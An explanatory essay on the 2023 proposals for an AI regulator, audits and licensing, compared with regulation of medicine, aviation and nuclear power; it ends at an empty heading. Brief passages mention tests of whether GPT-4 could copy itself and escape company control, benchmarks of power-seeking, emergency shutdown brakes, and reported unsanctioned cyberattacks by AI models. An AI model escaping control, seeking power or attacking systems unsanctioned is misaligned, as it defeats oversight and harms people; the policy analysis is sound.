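# Regulators, audits and certification for advanced AI: the proposals of 2023 and the precedents of medicine, aviation and nuclear power

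## What the 2023 proposals asked for, and the tools safety regulators use

A safety regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for an activity that could injure people. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear power all have one. In 2023 researchers, AI companies and legislators called for a similar dedicated regulator for advanced AI, independent audits of AI companies, and certification of their models before release. They were concerned about general-purpose AI, which learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks, from summarising text to writing computer code. The most capable general-purpose models of their time, which might have dangerous capabilities, are called frontier models.

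The calls followed closely on one product. On 14 March 2023 the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, at that time its most capable language model, as Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported. The year's main calls came in this order:

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies
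- 12 April: the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief
- 16 May: OpenAI's call for a licensing agency, at a hearing of a US Senate subcommittee
- July: *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a white paper from researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies
- 25 October: *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter from the youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute

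### The law when GPT-4 appeared

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before selling it, but no American law required it to. The closest thing to a federal rulebook was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, had released on 26 January 2023. Congress had told NIST to write it, and the agency announced it as guidance "for voluntary use". The Future of Life Institute complained in its April brief that the framework let an organisation "accept" the risks it created for everyone else. The complaint was fair, because a company could ignore the voluntary framework without breaking any law.

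The European Union was further along, though it had no law in force either. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the member states' governments agreed their position in December 2022. The European Parliament voted on its own version on 14 June 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023), and the three institutions then had to negotiate a common text. Britain was at an earlier stage. Its government issued a white paper on AI regulation around the same time as the open letter, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*.

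Many of the rules then in force or in preparation covered AI in particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought this approach valuable but incomplete, because it regulates particular uses and a general-purpose model has no single use. Its developer could release it to the whole public at once without a regulator reviewing it first.

### The regulator's tools

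Most safety regulation starts from a standard, a written statement of what a thing must be or do. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, and the maker may use any material that passes. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out a steel pipe however well it performs. A standard can also cover too little of a product. A standard for a coffee pot's cord, for example, does not ensure that the heating element is electrically safe. Similarly, testing an AI model by itself leaves out what the model can do once a customer has connected it to a search engine and other software.

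Two tools, registration and incident reporting, only give the regulator information. Through registration, the regulator learns who is active in a field. Firms that make medical devices for the American market must generally register every year with the US Food and Drug Administration, and the FDA warns consumers that being listed in its database does not mean a firm or its device is approved. The warning is necessary because some sellers display official-looking "registration certificates", which the agency does not issue. Through incident reporting, the regulator learns what has gone wrong, as when an employer must notify the labour inspectorate that a machine has injured a worker. Twenty reports about the same machine suggest a design fault that a single report might not reveal.

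Other tools prohibit an activity until the government permits it. A licence is permission to operate a business, which the government can withdraw. Banks, for example, need one. Product approval applies to what a company sells. A pharmaceutical company may not sell a new drug until the regulator has accepted the evidence from its trials. Under this second kind of regime, called approval regulation, a company may not sell, or sometimes even develop, a product until a regulator accepts that it is safe.

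The words for different kinds of checks have fairly exact meanings. A test measures a characteristic by a set procedure, as a laboratory does with a blood sample. An inspection examines the thing itself and relies more on the inspector's judgement. *Conformity assessment*, from the international standards organisation ISO, gives the regular check of a fire extinguisher as an example. An audit uses records and other evidence to find out whether an organisation meets its requirements. The auditor of a food factory, for instance, compares the cleaning logs with the written procedure. AI researchers use the word "evaluation" for what would be called a test here, such as an attempt to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Many of them also want broader third-party audits, in which an independent body would examine a company's systems, practices and claims, with access to information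 that the public does not have.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. The ENERGY STAR label on an efficient refrigerator, for example, is based on certification. Carnahan and Phelps stress that a test report alone is not such a statement.

The value of such a statement depends heavily on who makes it. The maker is called the first party, the customer the second, and someone independent of both the third. A maker may test its own goods and sign a supplier's declaration that they comply. Carnahan and Phelps consider this suitable mainly where a failure would do little damage, or where the law can punish the maker and get bad products off the market. A customer may run its own tests before buying. Only an independent party can certify, and American law requires independent laboratories for children's products.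 Laboratories and certifiers must be checked too, so an outside body accredits them, confirming that they are competent and impartial. A government can delegate much of this work and still supervise it, as the American government does with radio transmitters. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify the devices, then requires them to sample certified devices from suppliers or the market and report to it every year.

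All the tools described so far can be used before anyone is harmed, while recall and liability come later. In a recall, a manufacturer takes back a product found to be dangerous, such as a toy that children can choke on. Liability lets a person who fell from a defective ladder claim compensation from the company that made it, and under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. Fines are imposed after a rule is broken, though not always after an injury. The division is a little rough, because a company that expects to lose lawsuits will take more care beforehand, and a regulator can revoke a licence long after granting it.

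The choice between early and late rules matters more for AI than for toys, because a manufacturer can recall toys but not copies of a model that have spread online. In February 2023 the technology company Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. The main reason to hesitate about early rules, according to the same paper, is that a government may write the wrong requirements into law if it acts before anyone knows how to measure the danger. In 2023 there was no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities on which to base such requirements.

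### How a company makes and releases a frontier model

Preventive rules can apply at several stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean data, such as text and images, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called the model's weights. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

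Developers then post-train the model, which means training it further on selected examples and rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can confirm as correct. They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build the model into a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

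GPT-4 illustrates the timing of these steps. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of its safety work, dates the end of training to August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. They tested early versions, and OpenAI changed the model in response to their findings. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. That short interval is less alarming because they had tested similar versions in the preceding weeks and months. But the outside experts had examined a slightly different model from the one released, so a rule that requires "testing before release" has to specify which version must be tested.

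A company can also use a model internally before selling it, or without ever selling it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment. Such models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with more access, including in some cases the ability to change the company's code or start new training runs. Internal deployment is now a large part of how AI companies operate. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI wrote about 90% of the code there. A rule that takes effect when a product reaches the market does not cover internal deployment. A rule that relies on user complaints or outside researchers' findings does not work either, because nobody outside the company sees the system.

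Developers keep adjusting a model after release and connecting it to new tools and data, and customers may train it further for their own purposes. Sometimes the model improves with no change to its weights. Users of earlier language models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning considerably improved performance on some problems. A certificate issued on the day of release may therefore be out of date within months.

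Proposals differ in which of these moments they choose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the phrase "release gate" for the most familiar choice, a check just before the public gets access. If the tests there do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The paper would add tests during the training run, to catch a threat sooner. Other proposals and laws attach elsewhere:

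| Moment | What a rule could require | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A risk assessment as the condition for using large amounts of computing power | Future of Life Institute |
| Before and during training | A development licence, with security against theft of the weights | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Internal use | Quarterly summaries for the authorities, under Californian and New York laws of 2025 | Kwon and Casper |
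| Release | Certification by an accredited independent auditor | Future of Life Institute |
| Release | A deployment licence | Anderljung and colleagues |
| After release | A new risk assessment when significant facts about the model's capabilities emerge | Anderljung and colleagues |

The argument for the early rows is that a thief can copy the weights before release and that internal use can also do damage. The later rows give a regulator more to examine. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator can judge only the company's plans and precautions.

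### Five questions for comparing the cases

Words like "licence" and "audit" cover very different arrangements, and two regimes with the same name may have little in common. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What activity does the regime cover?
2. At what moment does the check take place?
3. Who judges?
4. By what test?
5. What can the judge do, and who pays for the judging?

GPT-4 is a baseline for comparison because OpenAI settled nearly all of these points itself in March 2023. It set the scope of its published safety analysis, leaving out the model's ability to handle images and any custom training that customers might add. It decided when to run the tests. It engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk, and acknowledged that its selection favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The standards were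 the company's own content policy and the experts' judgement. One of the outside groups, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary assessment of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. No law would have given the testers power to delay the release if they had found that it could.

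## The open letter of March 2023 and its policy brief

In its open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange the pause quickly. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most other AI research could continue.

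Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned date, and pranksters added false names until the institute tightened its checks. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

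During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the work. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials. The institute cited as a precedent a principle of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That requirement is much weaker, since cars arguably meet it but kill people every day and so are not safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

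The institute also listed what governments and developers should build together, "at a minimum":

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- watermarks and similar methods to identify synthetic media and trace leaked models
- public funding for research on AI safety
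- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter devoted one sentence to this list. The institute explained most of the items three weeks later, in *Policymaking in the Pause*.

### Computing power, certificates and an agency

The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to control computing power because it is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. Few companies supply the specialised chips that training requires. Developers would get access to large amounts of computing power only after completing a comprehensive risk assessment, including a detailed plan for minimising the risks. Chip suppliers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to verify their customers' identities. The United States had required licences to export many of these chips since 2022, but the rules did not cover chips that a company accumulated within the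 country, and some foreign companies had avoided the controls by renting computing power.

Developers would need a certificate from an accredited third-party auditor before deploying any model that was general-purpose, trained with large amounts of computing power, or intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Meeting any one of these criteria would be enough, so the scope is very wide and includes a small program that scores loan applications and a modest chatbot. The institute suggested basing the scheme on conformity assessment, the procedure in the EU's draft AI Act for showing that a product meets legal requirements.

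For the national agencies, the institute adopted a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek had published in December 2021, in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. Korinek was writing about documents that a whistleblower had taken from Facebook, and drew two problems from them. Sometimes a company cannot make its AI do what it wants, as when Facebook tried to promote COVID-19 vaccines and spread misinformation about them instead. In other cases the AI does exactly what the company wants, such as keeping people on the site, and the rest of society bears the cost. Korinek thought that existing regulators left gaps and acted mostly after the damage. He proposed a federal AI Control Council with four powers:

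1. to monitor AI development and decide which advanced systems it oversees, for example by their computing power or the number of people they affect
2. to require impact assessments, define what companies must report, and carry out audits and experiments
3. to curtail the risks it finds and enforce remedies
4. to publish the lessons

Existing agencies would keep responsibility for their own fields. If a self-driving car crashed, the road safety agency would handle it and the council would only advise. Korinek took the American regulators of aviation and nuclear power as his models. Both issue permissions in advance, but none of his four powers covers approving a system before its release. The institute adopted the four powers almost unchanged and also wanted the agencies to require records of AI safety incidents.

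### A successor to GPT-4 under the brief

The institute made access to computing power conditional on "completion" of a risk assessment, without saying who would read the assessment or whether anyone could reject it. Suppose a company plans a successor to GPT-4 and needs 30,000 chips for four months. It writes its assessment and places an order with a cloud provider, which checks the company's identity. Even if the assessment concluded that the model might help terrorists, the company would seem to have met the condition, provided it attached a plan for reducing the risk.

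If the company had skipped the assessment, software built into the chips would alert the regulator to the unauthorised training run. In 2023 this alert system was a research proposal by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University, and the chips on sale had no such feature. The institute did not specify any tests to be run during training, so the next check would come when the model was finished.

An accredited auditor would then run the model through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some would concern weapons and others unethical behaviour. The institute cited the example of MACHIAVELLI, which measures how far a model seeks power or violates ethical rules while playing text-based games. The agency could also order an impact assessment. For a biomedical system, the agency's auditors would examine whether the system could help create new pathogens.

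To get the certificate, the company must show that it has taken "appropriate measures" against the risks, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable" and have procedures for limiting the harm. The institute defined neither phrase. If the model could guide a chemistry graduate through several steps of making a nerve agent, and the company's filters stopped 98 of every 100 such requests, one auditor might call the filters appropriate and the remaining risk tolerable, while another refused the certificate. The brief contains no maximum probability of harm and no baseline, such as what the graduate could learn from a search engine. It is also unclear whether the company, the auditor or the agency decides what is tolerable. The institute repeated the phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" in the brief, but as a condition for ending the pause, not for issuing a certificate.

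A short policy brief can reasonably leave numbers to a future agency. But Korinek's list does not clearly give the agency the power to set the auditors' standard, and the institute did not say who would choose or pay the auditors. If the company chose and paid them, it could hire the more lenient of two auditors.

The company could deploy the model once it had the certificate. The institute did not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether the company's own engineers could use the model earlier. A watermark in the model's parameters would help the company act against anyone who leaked a copy. If the model caused harm, the company would be strictly liable. A victim could also claim the full amount from another business that had deployed the model with the company's permission. The draft European rules required a new assessment after any substantial modification, but the institute did not say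 how much further training would invalidate its own certificate.

### Objections and replies

Some of the first critics were researchers whose work the letter cited. Four of them had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and they replied through DAIR (2023), a research institute. They agreed that synthetic media should be watermarked, but they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted rules that made companies disclose their training data and model designs. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, gave an example of present harm in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77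 articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

The institute replied that people could worry about current and future systems at once. Bengio agreed in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, and added that harms to people alive today were more tangible. The criticism fits the letter better than the brief. Under the brief, a credit-scoring system would need a certificate, and a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition would be recorded. Still, the institute made no recommendation on data workers' pay or on the artists whose work companies used for training.

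Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought the institute exaggerated the danger. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation from April 2023, LeCun compared the debate to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. Ng rejected the institute's comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to experiments with recombinant DNA. He argued that a virus could escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic risk that an AI would. That claim looked much less safe by September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited unsanctioned cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, made a better objection to comparisons with nuclear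 weapons in ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*. She noted that a nuclear weapon is only one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications.

LeCun was willing to regulate products that endanger the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. His view would allow certification before release in principle, but not a condition on computing power, which applies before there is a product. But rules for products alone would not cover internal use of a model or its theft before release.

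Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that controls on building models could work, because models were getting cheaper, many people knew how to build them, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules adapted to each application. They were right about models already in circulation, but training a frontier model is still very expensive, so a control on large training runs would reach the few companies that can afford it.

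Other critics asked exactly what the laboratories should stop. Margaret Mitchell, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The institute answered that the total computation used in training was a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one.

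Altman also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. In May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). A pause would therefore have slowed OpenAI little at first, and probably slowed Google more, because Google was developing its Gemini model.

Many people thought a pause could not be enforced. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who did not believe that China or Russia would stop, and Ng, who objected that only governments could enforce a pause. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli worried that if only conscientious developers heeded the letter, they would lose ground to reckless ones. The institute replied that six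 months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that its governance measures would take longer than that. The objection about China would have applied more strongly to a pause long enough to put those measures in place.

Few signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause. They wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. None of the respondents would leave AI entirely to the market, but their views otherwise differed widely. One did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, while another thought any system more powerful than GPT-4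 too dangerous to build. The sample was small and self-selected, as the students acknowledged, but it shows that signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting the institute's whole programme.

### What governments adopted

Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute described its policy in stronger terms. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it asked for registration of large accumulations of computing power, audits, and deployment licences that developers would get only by proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, said in the release that no new laws had passed.

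In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, gave its assessment after a year. No company had paused, and if anything they had sped up. He welcomed three developments: President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government; a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, promising cooperation; and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. He still wanted independent audits, stronger regulators and liability for AI companies.

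President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirements for large models, on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 he signed an order that revived part of the idea behind those requirements in voluntary form. Several agencies were to design a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models", and the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. This resembles Korinek's first power, but the government did not get the powers that went with it. Companies can choose whether to submit a model for testing in the 30 days before release. Some people involved had pushed to make this compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with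 latest executive order* (2026), but the final text expressly denies any authority to create a mandatory licence.

The European Union adopted more of the list. Its AI Act has the European Commission supervise general-purpose models and imposes extra duties on those trained with the most computation, but it does not require an independent auditor to certify models before release. A separate directive of 2024 extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. That is narrower than the institute's proposal, under which a victim would not have to show a defect.

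No government has imposed the pause. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. About 134,000 people have signed the call. Support for slowing down has also grown inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate pause. Amodei called for an actual slowdown that September. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, and Altman both agreed. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as OpenAI's employees.

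## OpenAI's call for a licensing agency and the Senate's response

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate asked three witnesses how Congress should regulate AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would create a new agency to license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, also wanted an agency, but Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

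### Altman's three measures

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. He named three:

1. A new agency would license any work above a certain scale of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One test would check whether the model can copy itself and escape from the company's control.
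3. Independent experts, belonging neither to the company nor to the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This was a call for approval regulation, because a company could not deploy a model that failed. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked which systems the law would cover. Altman said the easiest method would be a computing-power threshold, which the government would have to adjust as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold but thought it would be harder to write. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents.

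GPT-4 may already have met the first of these criteria. Altman had told the senators that the power of such models to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited a then unpublished study in which a language model changed its users' views. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for AI as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have needed a licence for anything it was selling. The biological criterion is better because testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Influence on behaviour is too broad a criterion, since almost any advertisement would meet it.

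Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he suggested that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Registration is the weaker requirement, because it only informs the government. He did not mention a new agency, and proposed that a broad range of experts and organisations write the safety standards and keep them up to date. Congress could have met the written proposal by setting up a register and a standards committee.

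Altman was also inconsistent about when the check should happen. He told Kennedy it should come before deployment, but in his written statement the requirements applied to development as well. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about the six-month pause, Altman replied that what mattered was audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. Since a model can't be tested before it is trained, he presumably meant checks on the company's plans or the model's predecessor.

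Altman told the senators that OpenAI already obtained independent audits before each release. Marcus disputed this in his written testimony, saying that to his knowledge the company had not submitted to any. He was right if "audit" has its usual meaning, because the outside experts who tested GPT-4 did not examine the company itself.

### The other two witnesses

Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Before releasing a system to something like 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough. For Marcus that meant showing that the benefits outweighed the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would review the argument. He did not object to releasing a system to one million or ten million people, which might expose problems while there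 was still time to fix them. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. He thought the subject was large enough for a cabinet-level department.

A threshold based on the number of users suits some harms, such as false medical advice, which does more damage the more people read it. But a model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous even if it has only one malicious user. The threshold would also miss a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

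Montgomery asked for what IBM calls "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI. She compared AI to a wrench, which a mechanic can use to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, with different safety rules for each. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets credit, and test those systems for bias. She said existing regulators could start on this at once, and worried that a debate about a new agency would delay action on harms already happening.

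Montgomery did not hold this position firmly. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she said that some tools potentially should require one. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble specialist agency, she said "absolutely". Hirono also criticised her proposal, pointing out that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator cannot tell from the tool how it will be used. Senator Christopher Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

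### Where the senators stood

The law firm Pillsbury, in a summary of the hearing for its clients, listed Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch as supporters of an agency. Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. He expected the fear of losing a licence to keep companies careful. Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself. Two days after the hearing, he and Michael Bennet reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act, which would create a regulator for the technology industry. The bill was meant to promote competition, consumer protection and the public interest, not to set up testing of dangerous models.

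The two leaders of the subcommittee had more doubts. Hawley, its senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance when a foreign government produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit alone would be effective, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles" around them if they lacked scientific expertise.

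### Microsoft's blueprint

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power, published a plan of its own. In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the company's president, Brad Smith, divided the AI industry into three layers and proposed different rules for each:

- **Applications.** Courts and agencies would mostly apply existing law to the products that people use.
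- **Models.** Developers of highly capable models would need a licence under new regulations, preferably from a new government agency.
- **Infrastructure.** Companies that run the data centres where such models are trained and used would have obligations too.

Some of these obligations came from the rules for banks, which must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The developer of a powerful model would have to "know the cloud" on which the model runs. Whoever dealt directly with customers would have to know who they were, at least for sensitive uses. In April, the Future of Life Institute had proposed similar identity checks for cloud companies.

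Microsoft proposed a second licence, for data centres. The government would decide which of the AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as electrical grids or city traffic, were high-risk. Operators would have to build "safety brakes" into these systems, and the government would ensure that they tested the brakes regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, whose owners could also apply the brakes. If the software managing a city's water supply began to behave dangerously and its operator lost control, the data centre's owner could still shut it down.

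The second layer of protection is sensible, since an operator's own controls may fail along with the system. It would also suit Microsoft commercially, because the company rents out data centres and could get a licence for critical work more easily than a small competitor could.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Despite Hawley's doubts about agencies, he and Blumenthal announced a plan for one on 8 September 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a copy in a database of AI laws and proposals, is about a page long. These are the clauses that concern the licensing body:

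- **Who must register.** Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.
- **What they must maintain.** Programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The licence depends on these.
- **What the body may do.** Audit companies that seek a licence, and enforce the law when AI causes harm.
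- **Who else may enforce.** Possibly the attorneys general of the states, alongside the federal body.
- **What it must publish.** A database on models and on serious incidents, and reports on technical progress and economic effects such as job losses.
- **Who may work there.** Only people subject to strong rules on conflicts of interest, to limit capture and the movement of staff between the regulator and the industry.

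The proposal would also let victims sue AI companies, as Hawley had wanted, and have Congress clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.

The senators named GPT-4, so their framework covered a product that Altman would probably have left out, but they set a weaker requirement. Altman wanted tests that a model must pass, while the framework makes the licence conditional on having a testing programme. Suppose a company tests a model properly, finds that it gives real help with a nerve agent, files the result and releases the model anyway. The company would have the required testing programme, but whether it kept its licence would depend on what the licensing body expected of its risk management, which the framework leaves open. The senators also did not say who would pay for the audits.

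Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress has not enacted the licensing regime.

### The argument from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Hawley and Marcus both raised this concern at the hearing. Marcus feared that rules would be so burdensome that only big companies could comply, without really changing anything.

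The first is about cost. Testing, audits and paperwork cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year to obtain and keep. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The large company might then welcome the rule, because it can easily afford the licence and would face fewer competitors.

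The second part is expertise, because a regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies that build the models. The regulator therefore either asks those companies how to test or hires their former employees, some of whom will want to go back. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers this movement of staff nearly unavoidable. She adds that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that relies on the industry's benchmarks has the same effect as one the industry wrote.

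The third part concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. A licence might require the holder to monitor users, report incidents and withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI can do this because customers reach its best models through its own servers, but a developer that has published its weights cannot. The regulator would have to either exempt open models, which would leave a large gap in oversight, or in effect forbid their release, which would shield the companies that helped to write the rules from a source of cheap competition.

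The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation to keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities and had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since 1938. The comparison with AI is limited because the board restricted routes and fares to protect the airlines' finances, while a regulator that judges only safety has less justification for turning away a competent newcomer.

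There is less evidence about AI. Nobody at the hearing showed that OpenAI had asked for licences in order to hinder its competitors, and Altman raised this danger himself. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, while leaving start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects room to work. But he also saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch.

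Altman gave Ossoff the usual reply to this argument, which is that a threshold exempts small firms. The reply answers the first part of the argument fairly well, because anyone who can afford to develop a leading system can also afford a $5 million licence. It is weaker if the threshold is based on capability, because a small company that found a cheaper way to train a powerful model would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Khan calls the requirements a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and thinks their effect depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance.

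A threshold does not reduce the regulator's reliance on companies for expertise, and may increase it, since the only companies still covered are the ones the regulator most needs to consult. The proposed remedies are procedural. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework includes rules on conflicts of interest, and Khan would also have the regulator publish its test methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final wording under public control. Safety and competition still conflict over open models above the threshold, and exempting small developers does not resolve this.

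Hawley's alternative, lawsuits, avoids regulatory capture because it doesn't rely on an agency. Lawsuits work tolerably for a false accusation or a biased credit decision, where a court can award money. They are much less useful against a catastrophe, because the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage and many of the victims may be dead.

### What Washington did instead

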